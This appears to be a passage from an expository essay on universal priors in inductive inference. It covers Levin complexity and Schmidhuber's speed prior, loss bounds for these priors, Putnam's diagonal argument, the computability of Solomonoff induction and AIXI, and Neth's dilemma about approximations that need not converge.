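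This weakens the case for using the same weights in practice, although realistic rivals still cannot get far ahead of $M^q$, since unlimited time only makes it harder to beat. The reason for preferring accessible methods was that a forecaster should compete with methods it could have used, and it could not have used a program that runs for longer than the universe has existed. The guarantee also does not carry over to a computable substitute for $M^q$, because for every computable predictor there is another that takes about the same time to run, confidently predicts the opposite, and can get ahead of the first without limit.

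A and B illustrate the problem. If neither is on the tape, A is more accessible because it is four bits shorter, but it needs 4,096 steps to reproduce the data, while B needs 16. A forecaster who has time for only 1,000 steps before the next bit arrives can use B but not A.

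## The view that slow programs deserve less weight

A prior can allow for limited time by giving less weight to slower programs as well as longer ones. In the 1970s Leonid Levin worked out a natural way to combine the two, in which doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit of code. Program B is four bits longer than A but 256 times as fast, so it gets more weight under this rule. A practical reason to use such a prior is that forecasters have to finish their calculations on time. Jürgen Schmidhuber goes further and argues that fast programs are more likely to be true, because whatever computes the world has limited resources.

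### Levin's complexity and search

The *Levin complexity* of a string $x$ is

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. A scores $10+12=22$, because 4,096 is $2^{12}$, and B scores $14+4=18$. If no other program scores lower, $Kt(x)$ is 18, even though the shortest program for $x$ has only 10 bits.

The formula comes from Levin's search, a method for finding a program that prints $x$ without knowing how long any candidate will take. Running the candidates one at a time could fail, because a program that runs forever would block all those after it. Levin's search therefore proceeds in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. A program gets half as many steps for each extra bit of code and twice as many in each new phase. By Kraft's inequality, phase $i$ takes at most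 $2^i$ steps in total.

B first gets the 16 steps it needs in phase 18, and A first gets its 4,096 steps in phase 22. The search completes phase 18 within about 520,000 steps and phase 22 within about 8.4 million, so it finds B much sooner. This happens even though A gets 16 times as many steps as B in every phase that includes both. In general, $x$ first appears in phase $Kt(x)$, rounded up.

Schmidhuber's FAST procedure runs all programs in the same phases, without searching for anything in particular. It produces each computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for that sequence would on its own, apart from a constant factor, which is about $2^{15}$ for a 14-bit program such as B. Under his earlier Great Programmer, which divided the steps according to each program's place in the list, B's slowdown was at least $2^{16{,}384}$.

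### The speed prior

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned this procedure into a prior. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gives it half the probability:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x\ \text{in phase}\ i}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

A coin-tossing experiment gives the same prior. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes $i$ tosses, limit the machine to $2^i$ steps. Then run the machine on random input, halving the limit each time it reads a bit. $S(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints $x$ before it reaches the limit.

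Length counts twice in this prior, because the coin tosses have to spell out the program and each bit also halves the time left to run it. A appears on the tape with probability $2^{-10}$ and needs a budget of at least $2^{22}$ steps, which has probability $2^{-21}$. B appears with probability $2^{-14}$ and needs at least $2^{18}$ steps, which has probability $2^{-17}$. Both products are $2^{-31}$, so A and B tie.

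Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that $S$ always behaves this way. Up to a constant factor, it gives each program a weight of $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$. They proposed a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

| Prior | Weight of a program | A | B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior $M$ | $2^{-\ell}$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-14}$ | 16 to 1 for A |
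| Schmidhuber's speed prior $S$ | $2^{-2\ell}/t$, up to a constant | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-32}$ | 1 to 1 |
| The variant $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-\ell}/t$ | $2^{-22}$ | $2^{-18}$ | 16 to 1 for B |

The variant can be interpreted as the coin-tossing experiment behind $M$, except that someone may switch the machine off at any time, and the chance that it runs for at least $t$ steps is $1/t$. B then has a $2^{-14}$ chance of being on the tape and a 1/16 chance of finishing.

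Penalizing running time changes how a learner updates. Under $M$, the odds between two programs stay fixed until their predictions differ. Under $S_{Kt}$, the odds can shift before then, because $t(p,x)$ increases as $x$ gets longer. Suppose a 10-bit program needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits and a 14-bit program needs only $n$ steps. The odds are 16 to $n$ in favor of the shorter program. They are even after 16 bits, and after a million bits they favor the faster program by 62,500 to 1, although both programs have made identical predictions. Schmidhuber proved for $S$, and Filan and colleagues for $S_{Kt}$, that if programs fall ever further behind a fast program for the same data, their share of the weight goes to zero.

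Giving slow programs less weight makes sense if the machine can be switched off. A machine running the slow program would probably have been switched off before printing a million bits, so the fact that data keep arriving is evidence for the fast program. Someone who doesn't think the world is liable to stop this way has no such reason to change the odds.

Speed priors still need to penalize length, because a program that copies B's output for a million bits and then prints the opposite of each later bit can run almost as fast as B.

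### Limited resources as a reason for belief

Schmidhuber derives his prior from the postulate that the total prior probability of all data that the most efficient procedure cannot compute within $t$ steps should be inversely proportional to $t$. All the data that take more than a million steps to compute then share a probability of around one in a million. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) instead writes "at most inversely proportional".

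$S_{Kt}$ can be shown to satisfy the weaker wording as follows. If no program can print $x$ within $t$ steps, $S_{Kt}$ divides the weight of every program for $x$ by more than $t$. Without that division, these weights would add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality, so with it they add up to at most $1/t$. The Solomonoff prior has no comparable limit, and would give A a weight of 1/1,024 even if A took $10^{100}$ steps to print its first bit.

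Schmidhuber's argument for the postulate assumes that a machine generates our observations deterministically. He calls this more radical than Solomonoff's assumption, which requires only that the probabilities be computable and so allows true randomness. He finds it plausible that such a machine, if it exists, has a resource problem, because some things are much harder to compute than others.

Schmidhuber makes the argument more concrete by returning to the Great Programmer. A programmer who wanted to run every universe, or search them for something, would sensibly use FAST. An observer inside one of those universes doesn't know which phase the computation has reached. But the observer can assume that the programmer is less likely to run a computation the more computing time it needs, and that the probability of having reached a phase approaches zero for later and later phases. Schmidhuber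 thinks the speed prior follows directly from this, and he uses it to make physical predictions, such as that a fast hidden algorithm determines the timing of radioactive beta decay.

The other argument for the speed prior is that a computer can calculate it. Unlike the approximation of $M$ from below, the approximation of $S$ has a known margin of error, because everything the first $k$ phases leave out adds up to at most $2^{-k}$. In the example, A and B alone contribute at least $2^{-30}$ to $S(x)$, so 34 phases are enough to find $S(x)$ to within 10%, which takes at most about 34 billion steps. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber suggests using the speed prior to scale AIXI's approach down to something computable.

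These two arguments are independent. Someone who thinks the world's computer has unlimited resources could still use $S$ as the best prior a real machine can calculate, and someone who believes $S$ is true might still find 34 billion steps too many to run. Only the argument about the world's resources gives a reason to think B is more likely than weighting by $2^{-\text{length}}$ would make it.

### What speed priors can learn

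Speed priors are not universal in the strict sense, because they lack dominance. If a 14-bit program generates the data, $M$ assigns the data a probability of at least $2^{-14}$ however long the program runs, but the lower bound under $S_{Kt}$ falls to $2^{-14}/t$ after $t$ steps.

For a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the steps it needs for $n$ bits grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, the loss is small. The total log loss of $S_{Kt}$ on the first $n$ bits is at most

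$$\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x_{1:n}).$$

If a 14-bit program takes $n^2$ steps, the bound on the total loss of $S_{Kt}$ is 54 bits after a million predictions, compared with 14 for $M$. $S_{Kt}$ loses at least one bit each time the bit it makes more likely is wrong, so a forecaster who always names that bit makes at most 54 mistakes in a million. For $S$ the bound is about 67 bits, because it counts the 14 bits of code twice.

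The guarantee is worthless for slow programs. If the same program took $2^n$ steps, the bound for $S_{Kt}$ would be $14+n$ bits, which is worse than the loss from giving every bit a probability of 1/2. $M$ would still lose at most 14 bits. A learner that uses a speed prior may therefore never learn a short rule that takes very long to compute.

Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for random sources. The source $\mu$ must be *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that a polynomial-time program can calculate $\mu(x)$ to within a constant factor. Let $L$ be the expected number of errors made by a forecaster who knows $\mu$. A forecaster using $S_{Kt}$ then makes at most

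$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

additional errors on average, where $D_n$ grows only in proportion to $\log n$. If the informed forecaster makes 100,000 errors in a million predictions and $D_n$ is 37, the bound allows about 3,900 more.

The proof does not work for Schmidhuber's own prior, $S$. To reproduce random data, a program must contain roughly $-\log_2\mu(x)$ bits that pick out $x$ among the source's possible outputs. $S$ penalizes these bits twice, so the proof guarantees only about $\mu(x)^2$, divided by a polynomial factor, where $S_{Kt}$ guarantees about $\mu(x)$. A rough calculation for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time suggests what might go wrong. Squaring the probabilities turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.09, which corresponds to an 84% chance of heads. This does not prove that $S$ overshoots, but Filan and colleagues suspect that the good result for random sources does not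 hold for $S$.

Counting length twice does make $S$ much easier to calculate:

| | $S$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic polynomial-time sequence | Order $\log n$ | Order $\log n$ |
| Good predictions for random sources | Unproved | Proved if estimable in polynomial time |
| Upper limit on computing time, for any $x$ | Exponential in $n$ | Doubly exponential in $n$ |
| Upper limit along a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |

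The difference comes from long programs. After $k$ phases, programs of more than $k$ bits have not run, and some of them might finish almost as soon as the machine has read them. Under $S_{Kt}$, these unrun programs could still contribute a total of about $1/k$, compared with $2^{-k}$ under $S$. In the example of A and B, Filan and colleagues' method would need up to 4.9 million phases to find $S_{Kt}(x)$ to within 10%, and each phase takes twice as long as the last.

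No method can compute either prior in polynomial time for all strings. If one could, a polynomial-time program could calculate at every step which bit the prior makes less likely, and print that bit. Because this sequence takes only polynomial time to compute, a forecaster using the prior should make only a logarithmic number of errors on it. But the forecaster would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

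Fixing a time limit in advance avoids the contradiction. Filan and colleagues describe an older method by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time but covers only sources whose running time and description length fall below chosen limits. $S_{Kt}$ does not require these limits, but it takes longer to compute. Filan and colleagues leave open whether the loss bounds can be improved and how much computation the two priors need. They also suggest a mixture that would directly reduce the weight of each probabilistic hypothesis according to its computing time, but they do not know how hard the mixture would be to compute.

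### Fast sources that nobody can predict quickly

Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that a world that runs on a fast program is also fast to predict. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Most researchers believe that one-way functions exist, although nobody has proved it.

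Suppose a source picks two large primes at random, prints their product, and then prints the primes. Its program is short and fast, but reliably predicting what follows the product requires factoring it. In principle $S_{Kt}$ predicts such a source well, because the tapes that begin with the source's code lose only a polynomial factor of weight for running time. But calculating the prediction requires finding which of those tapes fit the product, which means factoring it.

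Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, study a *time-bounded universal distribution*, which is roughly the counterpart of $M$ for processes that run within a polynomial time limit. They show that a computer can efficiently sample complete histories from it. But sampling a continuation of a given history, which a forecaster needs to do, is hard if one-way functions exist.

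The difficulty already appears in deciding whether some program of at most $s$ bits prints $x$ within $t$ steps. The time limit makes this decidable, since one can run every such program for $t$ steps. That takes a few million steps for $s=10$ and $t=4{,}096$, but each additional bit of $s$ doubles the work. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey the links between questions of this kind, learning and cryptography. They explain that if standard cryptographic conjectures hold, no efficient method can learn from every efficient source. So even a learner who is sure that the world can be computed quickly may have no fast way to predict it.

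Voitovych and colleagues nevertheless found a use for the complete histories. In their setting, a learner sees a stream of items and guesses a label of 0 or 1 for each. An unknown process generates the items in polynomial time, and the items can depend on each other in arbitrarily complicated ways. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. To make up for not knowing the process, the learner draws artificial streams from the universal distribution.

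With enough artificial streams, the learner's share of wrong labels falls to zero if the class has a finite *VC dimension* (the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible combination). For example, rules that give 1 to every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. They are easy to learn when the items are independent draws, but an adversary who chooses the items can make any learner fail. A time limit on the process is enough to make the rules learnable again.

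The learner never has to predict the items, so it does not matter if they contain the factors of a large number. But the guarantee improves slowly. If the learner draws $T^2$ artificial streams for $T$ items, the largest term in the per-item bound falls only as $1/\log T$, so halving it requires squaring the number of items. Voitovych and colleagues show that this trade-off between the number of samples and the quality of the simulator is essentially the best possible. They assume only that the process stays within a time limit. A learner can accept this without believing that, among processes well within the limit, faster ones are more likely.

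### When to stop looking for a shorter program

A learner's prior also affects how long it is worth searching for a better explanation. Suppose the shortest program that produces $x$ within 16 steps is B, at 14 bits, and the shortest within 4,096 steps is A, at 10 bits. Raising the limit from 16 steps to 1,000 brings no improvement, but raising it to 4,096 shortens the description by 4 bits. Raising it to a million may or may not be worthwhile.

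In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask how well the record of such drops predicts further ones. They find that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last. For the same record, a learner with an algorithmic prior, which favours strings that have short programs, expects quadratically more further compression than a learner with a plain length prior. Experiments with three simple universal systems, including the cellular automaton Rule 110, confirmed the theoretical trends.

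Speed priors also bear on when to stop searching, because they make slow explanations improbable from the start. Before any data arrive, $S_{Kt}$ assigns a probability of at most one in a million to the data being produced by a program that runs for more than a million steps. This is a good reason to stop searching early if the speed prior is true, but if the prior is only a convenience, a learner that stops early may miss a short program that took a long time to produce the data.

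### Why $1/t$

A penalty for running time need not be exactly $1/t$, and the choice decides which of A and B comes out ahead:

| Penalty | Odds |
|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 for A |
| $1/\sqrt t$ | 1 to 1 |
| $1/t$ | 16 to 1 for B |
| $1/t^2$ | 4,096 to 1 for B |

As with length, the theorems about prediction cannot show which of these weightings is right. Dividing by $t$ adds $\log_2 t$ bits to the loss bound and dividing by $t^2$ adds $2\log_2 t$. Both terms grow in proportion to $\log n$ for polynomial-time sequences. Only much harsher penalties, such as $2^{-t}$, would spoil the theorems' guarantee.

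If the postulate is worded with "at most", it does not settle the matter either. Filan and colleagues knew of no other priors that satisfied it and also shifted all the weight to the fastest programs in the long run. But the same proofs show that dividing each program's weight by $t^2$ gives a prior that does both.

Schmidhuber justifies the $1/t$ penalty by arguing that each phase takes twice as many steps as the last and should therefore be half as likely. However, as he points out, this makes the expected running time infinite. Phase $i$ has probability $2^{-i}$ and takes about $2^i$ steps, so each of the infinitely many phases adds about one step to the expected running time. A programmer limited to a finite number of steps on average would need a steeper penalty, such as $1/t^2$.

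The Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior* argues from experience that most of the data on an ordinary computer took a few microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours, and very few took days. This is some evidence that long computations are rarer than short ones, at least on machines that people use, but it does not support $1/t$ in particular. A day is about 86 billion microseconds, so under $1/t$ only one in 86 billion of the files that took at least a microsecond would have taken a day or more. Under $1/\sqrt t$ it would be about one in 290,000. "Very few" is compatible with either, but the gentler penalty makes A and B equally likely.

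### Steps on which machine

The invariance theorem covers program length but not running time. One machine may need many more steps than another for the same work, and the gap can widen as the work gets longer. Schmidhuber therefore recommends a reference machine with several work tapes, since a single-tape machine may need the square of the number of steps. If A and B both slowed down this much, their times would be $2^{24}$ and $2^8$, and the odds for B under $S_{Kt}$ would rise from 16:1 to 4,096:1. If only B slowed down, the two would have equal weight.

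The slowdown can also favour A. Schmidhuber takes seriously the idea that the universe runs on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same moment. Suppose A's 4,096 steps consist of 16 rounds of updating 256 cells, so the grid needs only 16 rounds to run A. If B's 16 steps have to happen one after another, the two programs take equally long, and the odds return to 16 to 1 in favour of A. If a grid computes the world, it would be odd to use the time on a sequential machine.

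Schmidhuber replies that a learner can predict well even if the data come from a different machine or an inefficient program. The speed prior still dominates the prior that describes the actual source, so the usual loss bounds apply, as long as the learner's reference machine can simulate the other machine with at most a constant-factor slowdown. If the slowdown is polynomial, the extra loss is still only logarithmic for fast sources. The reply is convincing as a defence of the speed prior for prediction. But if the 16 to 1 odds for B are supposed to be a fact about how likely the programs are, they have to refer to the machine that actually runs the world, and the learner does not know which machine that is.

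### What the world's computer can afford

Even a learner who accepts that a machine with limited resources computes the world has little reason to prefer B. Schmidhuber cites a limit of $10^{51}$ operations per second for each kilogram of matter, but this limit applies to computers built within our physics. He allows the Great Programmer greater resources than any possible in our universe, and requires only that they obey the general limits of computability. Those limits rule out infinite computations but do not favor shorter finite computations over longer ones.

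A machine that can run a universe can surely run a program for 4,096 steps. If the machine has a fixed but very large step limit, programs that exceed it are impossible, and running time gives no reason to prefer one program to another among the rest. Suppose the learner considers every power of two from $2^1$ to $2^{332}$ (about $10^{100}$) equally likely to be the limit. The chance that the limit allows A's 4,096 steps is then 321/332, and the chance that it allows B's 16 steps is 329/332. Multiplying these by the weights for length gives odds of 15.6 to 1 in favour of A, close to the Solomonoff prior's 16 to 1.

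Getting from limited resources to $1/t$ requires the further assumption that each doubling of the running time, starting from the first step, halves the chance that the computation takes place. A person who rents computing time might behave like that, since a longer job costs more and has to be worth more. The Great Programmer might too, if there is one and if he is limited by the number of steps. He could equally be limited by memory or program length, and a programmer who found long programs hard to write but easy to run would be more likely to produce A.

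## What computability can justify

Computability alone gives no reason to prefer one computable hypothesis to another. At most, it can justify the choice of which hypotheses to include. Universal priors cover every computable hypothesis and little else, and their defenders need a reason for choosing that set. They might argue that the world is computable, or that people and machines can only use computable methods.

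### Computable worlds and computable methods

By the convergence theorem, a universal prior's predictions approach the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is computable. Sterkenburg calls such a prior universally reliable. The assumption of a computable source is mild by the standards of statistics. It covers the digits of π, coins with any computable bias, and anything else a computer could simulate given enough time and random bits. One can defend it with the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that nature is computable.

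That thesis is hard to test because, for any finite record, there is a program that reproduces it, if only by containing a copy. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions of statisticians.

Statisticians do have those restrictions, which suggests a better argument. According to the original Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow by explicit rules. If so, every usable forecasting method is computable, whatever the world is like, and a forecaster can aim to do nearly as well as the best of them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way. He accepted that nobody can guarantee its success, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. Sterkenburg does not find Reichenbach's version convincing, but he considers the computable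 version more promising.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about sequences that no program can print. Suppose a universal computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. The probability that it eventually halts is a definite number, but no program can print all its binary digits. If nature produced those digits one by one, the Solomonoff prior $M$ would predict them no better than coin tosses, losing about one bit per digit. The claim that the world is computable would then be false. But every computable forecaster would also lose about one bit per digit, so $M$ would still do nearly as well as any method that someone could have used.

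A mixture that gives every computable predictor a positive weight has the usual regret bound relative to each of them on every sequence, which seems to be what the second argument requires. But the mixture is also supposed to be a forecasting method, so it should itself be computable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam challenged Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two requirements for an adequate definition: it should eventually detect any computable pattern, and a program should be able to calculate it. Putnam proved that no definition can meet both.

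No predictor meets both requirements. Let $p$ be any computable predictor, and build a sequence one bit at a time by the rule

$$x_{t+1}=\text{a bit to which } p \text{ gives probability at most } 1/2 \text{ after seeing } x_1\dots x_t.$$

At each step, at least one of the two possible next bits has probability at most 1/2 under $p$, because the two probabilities sum to 1. The sequence is computable, since a program can run $p$ and write down the less likely bit each time. But $p$ never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its predictions never come to reflect the pattern. Its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a program that prints the sequence has zero loss.

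For example, suppose $p$ estimates the chance of a 1 by Laplace's rule, as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ bits. The estimate starts at 1/2, so we can write either bit, and we choose 0. The estimate falls to 1/3, so we write 1, the less likely bit. That brings the estimate back to 1/2, and we write 0 again. The result is the obvious pattern 010101…, yet after a million bits the predictor has lost more than a million bits. We could add alternating sequences to its list of hypotheses, but the improved predictor would have its own diagonal sequence.

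Carnap replied that he wanted to consider only laws of *finite span*, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam had said that induction should detect patterns such as red at every prime-numbered position, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam's argument applies to anyone who claims to cover all computable patterns, but not to someone with Carnap's more modest aim, because a computable predictor can learn every law of finite span.

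Putnam thought that ordinary scientific practice could do better than Carnap's definition. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and they can always accept the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the truth, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this is a framework for methods rather than a particular method, and that its success depends on who proposes the hypotheses. If a program proposes them, the diagonal argument applies again. If scientists may add hypotheses as they think of them, a Bayesian can do the same. Putnam's result therefore limits every explicit method, Bayesian or not.

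### How the prior escapes and the predictions do not

Levin's semimeasures avoid the diagonal argument in the same way that partial functions, which may be undefined for some inputs, avoid an older one. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that return a number for every input. Then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would be computable and would differ from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. Partial functions avoid this contradiction because $g(n)$ can be undefined wherever $f_n(n)$ is. A program can list all the computable partial functions by listing all programs.

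The lower semicomputable semimeasures correspond to machines that may stop printing, and a program can list those machines. Their mixture $M$ is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class that it dominates. To build a diagonal sequence against $M$, a program would have to determine which continuation has the lower probability under $M$. It can only compute lower bounds that rise toward the two probabilities, and the smaller bound may later overtake the larger.

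Unfortunately, a forecaster needs $M(x1)/M(x)$, not just $M(x1)$. Both parts of this fraction can only rise as the calculation proceeds, but the fraction itself can rise or fall. Suppose that a computer approximates the prediction after data $x$ by running all programs for longer and longer:

| Steps allowed per program | Programs found | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | B | 0% |
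| 4,096 | A and B | 94% |
| A billion | A, B and an 8-bit program that prints 0 next | 20% |

The third row cannot be predicted from the first two. Leike and Hutter call this kind of procedure an *anytime algorithm*. A user can stop it at any time and take the current answer, but cannot tell how good that answer is.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence, starting with 1s. The sequence of endless 1s is computable, so after enough of them the predictor must give the next 1 a probability above 1/2. The procedure's estimate would eventually rise above 1/2 too, which would confirm this because the estimates never decrease. We then add a 0, followed by 1s until the procedure again confirms a probability above 1/2, then another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet it contains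 infinitely many 0s to which the predictor gave a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the convergence theorem, so the predictions are only limit-computable.

A forecaster can approximate a limit-computable method, but has to announce each prediction before the next bit arrives, and so needs a rule for when to stop calculating. Nobody can follow an uncomputable stopping rule, and Sterkenburg points out that a computable one makes the whole method computable, so it fails on its own diagonal sequence.

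### How uncomputable each version is

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter worked out exactly how hard several versions of the prior are to compute. They measured this partly by whether a machine would need a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop.

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what comes next |
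|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Approximable from below | Limit-computable |
| $M$, rescaled | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Measure mixture | Approximable from above with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| Measure mixture, rescaled | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

Rescaling $M$ turns it into an ordinary probability distribution by scaling up the probabilities of the two continuations at each step until they sum to the probability of the string they extend. This preserves dominance, because it never lowers a probability. After rescaling, one can no longer approximate the probability of a string from below, but the predictions stay at the same level of computability.

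The *measure mixture* removes the leak at its source by counting only programs that go on printing forever:

$$\overline{M}(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sum_{y\ \text{of length}\ n}M(xy).$$

The sum is the weight of the programs that print $x$ and then at least $n$ more bits, so it falls as $n$ grows and fewer programs qualify. A program that has printed a million bits may still stop printing, and no finite run can rule this out. Even an endless approximation therefore does not work here without an oracle.

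Leike and Hutter also proved that none of the entries in the table can be improved, although for the measure mixture they showed this only for specially built reference machines. They chose a set of numbers that no limit-computable procedure can decide. For each number $n$, their machine has a program that prints forever if $n$ is in the set and eventually stops printing if it is not. If the measure mixture were limit-computable, such a procedure could decide whether $n$ is in the set by comparing the probabilities of two strings.

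So the measure mixture, though tidier, is harder to approximate than $M$. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful, since ordinary computers cannot approximate anything beyond that level. $M$ meets this requirement, and the measure mixture fails it on at least some machines. Sterkenburg argues instead that if a forecaster gives up on computable predictions, a plain mixture over all computable probability distributions is simpler than $M$ and rests on a more natural assumption about the source. $M$ has an advantage only for someone who sees value in a prior being almost computable.

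### AIXI and nearly optimal actions

An agent that acts on the prior is at least as hard to compute as the prior itself. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine, with an argument much like Putnam's.

Suppose that a program could calculate AIXI's actions. An environment could then run the same program, give no reward as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and give the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, such as $2^{-100}$. As AIXI follows its policy and receives no reward, its expected reward per cycle eventually falls below $2^{-100}$. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least $2^{-100}$, and deviating would give an expected reward of at least that much per cycle.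 AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates its actions.

Two features make exact AIXI even harder to compute, and the first is the possibility of ties. In the two-lever example, AIXI is indifferent when the right lever gives exactly 16 units. The estimates of the two values could then swap places forever as they approach the same limit, and an agent that always preferred the higher estimate might never settle on a lever. Either lever would be equally good, but establishing that they are tied is very hard.

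The agent can solve this by accepting any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. For a single decision, it keeps its current choice until the estimate for another action is ahead by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter show that $\varepsilon$ can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little reward in the long run.

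The other difficulty affects agents with an infinite future. Hutter's original formula for them counts reward only from histories that never end, which raises the same problem as the measure mixture. Leike and Hutter replace it with a formula that also counts rewards received before a history ends.

These changes bring AIXI down to the same level of computability as $M$'s predictions. With a fixed lifetime, the exact agent is limit-computable with a halting oracle, and the nearly optimal agent is limit-computable without one. With an infinite future and the original formula, both agents move up one level, and on some machines even the nearly optimal agent is not limit-computable. The new formula removes that level, so a nearly optimal agent with an infinite future is limit-computable on every machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats these findings and adds a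 limit-computable agent that explores more than AIXI.

Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the prior rather than from planning. If an agent knows its environment's true probabilities, the environment is certain to continue forever, and a program can calculate how the agent discounts future rewards, then a nearly optimal agent is fully computable, though it may be very slow. Without that knowledge, the agent has to act before its estimates have settled, and some computable rule determines what it does at that moment. Limit-computability guarantees that longer deliberation would eventually lead to a nearly optimal choice, but it puts no limit on how long that would take.

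### Widening the class

If lower semicomputable semimeasures are an awkward class, one might try a larger one. Schmidhuber considers machines that can edit what they have already printed. A program on such a machine describes a string if its output eventually settles on that string. Some strings have much shorter descriptions on these machines. He uses these machines to define priors that dominate more hypotheses than $M$ does and are still limit-computable. He argues that anyone content with limit-computability should prefer one of these priors to $M$.

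The digits of the halting probability show how large the gain can be. A short program can estimate this probability by running all other programs in parallel and raising the estimate whenever one halts. It revises its printed digits as the estimate rises, and each digit eventually stops changing. A prior that gives this program a positive weight loses only a fixed number of bits on the whole infinite sequence, while $M$ loses about one bit per digit.

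But no forecaster could benefit from this, because anyone who predicts by a computable rule also loses about one bit per digit, whichever ideal the rule is meant to approximate. If we consider computable hypotheses because people can use nothing else, this advantage is no reason to prefer Schmidhuber's prior. Someone who thinks nature might produce such sequences has a better reason to include them, though that reason depends on a claim about the world.

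Widening the class further brings back Putnam's problem. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates every limit-computable probability distribution. The proof idea is familiar. With a halting oracle, one could calculate the predictions of any limit-computable predictor as precisely as necessary and keep choosing a bit that it does not expect. A machine that can edit its output could produce the same sequence in the limit, so the predictor fails on a member of its own class. Among the classes that the paper compares, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that a limit-computable prior can dominate. (Schmidhuber's intermediate class is not among them.)

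Sterkenburg adds that stronger oracles do not help, because the same two diagonal arguments apply at every higher level. He also argues that $M$, which some defenders might call the best available compromise between Putnam's two requirements, could equally count as failing both. Its predictions are not computable, and the class it covers is larger than the class of usable methods. If both requirements are necessary, no universal prediction method exists.

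### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known objections to the Solomonoff prior are that it depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually reply to the first that priors based on different machines converge, and to the second that people can use approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

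Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero, at least once they are rescaled into ordinary probabilities. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 showing that if two learners agree on this and see the same data, each expects with probability 1 that their disagreements will shrink to zero.

Any usable approximation has to be a computable probability distribution. By Putnam's argument, it gives probability zero to at least one infinite computable sequence, its own diagonal sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The two then disagree about which events are impossible, so the theorem no longer applies.

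Two learners can disagree more as they see more of the same data. Suppose Leo is certain that the data come from a fair coin, while Mia gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and gives the other 1/2 to a source that prints 0s forever. Both priors are computable. If the first 20 bits are all 0s, Mia is more than 99.999% sure that the next one will be 0, while Leo still says 50%. Mia is also almost certain that *every* later bit will be 0, while Leo gives this a probability of zero. More 0s increase their disagreement, and Mia thought this was 50% likely to happen before she saw any data. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that a learner in Mia's position must give positive probability to ending up in maximal disagreement with a learner like Leo.

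Leo's prior is very crude, and any serious approximation would include a source that prints only 0s. But every approximation leaves out some computable sequence, and different approximations can leave out different ones. If one learner approximates the prior for machine $U$ and another the prior for machine $V$, the effects of the choice of machine may therefore never disappear. Permanent differences can also arise between two learners who use the same machine but approximate its prior differently.

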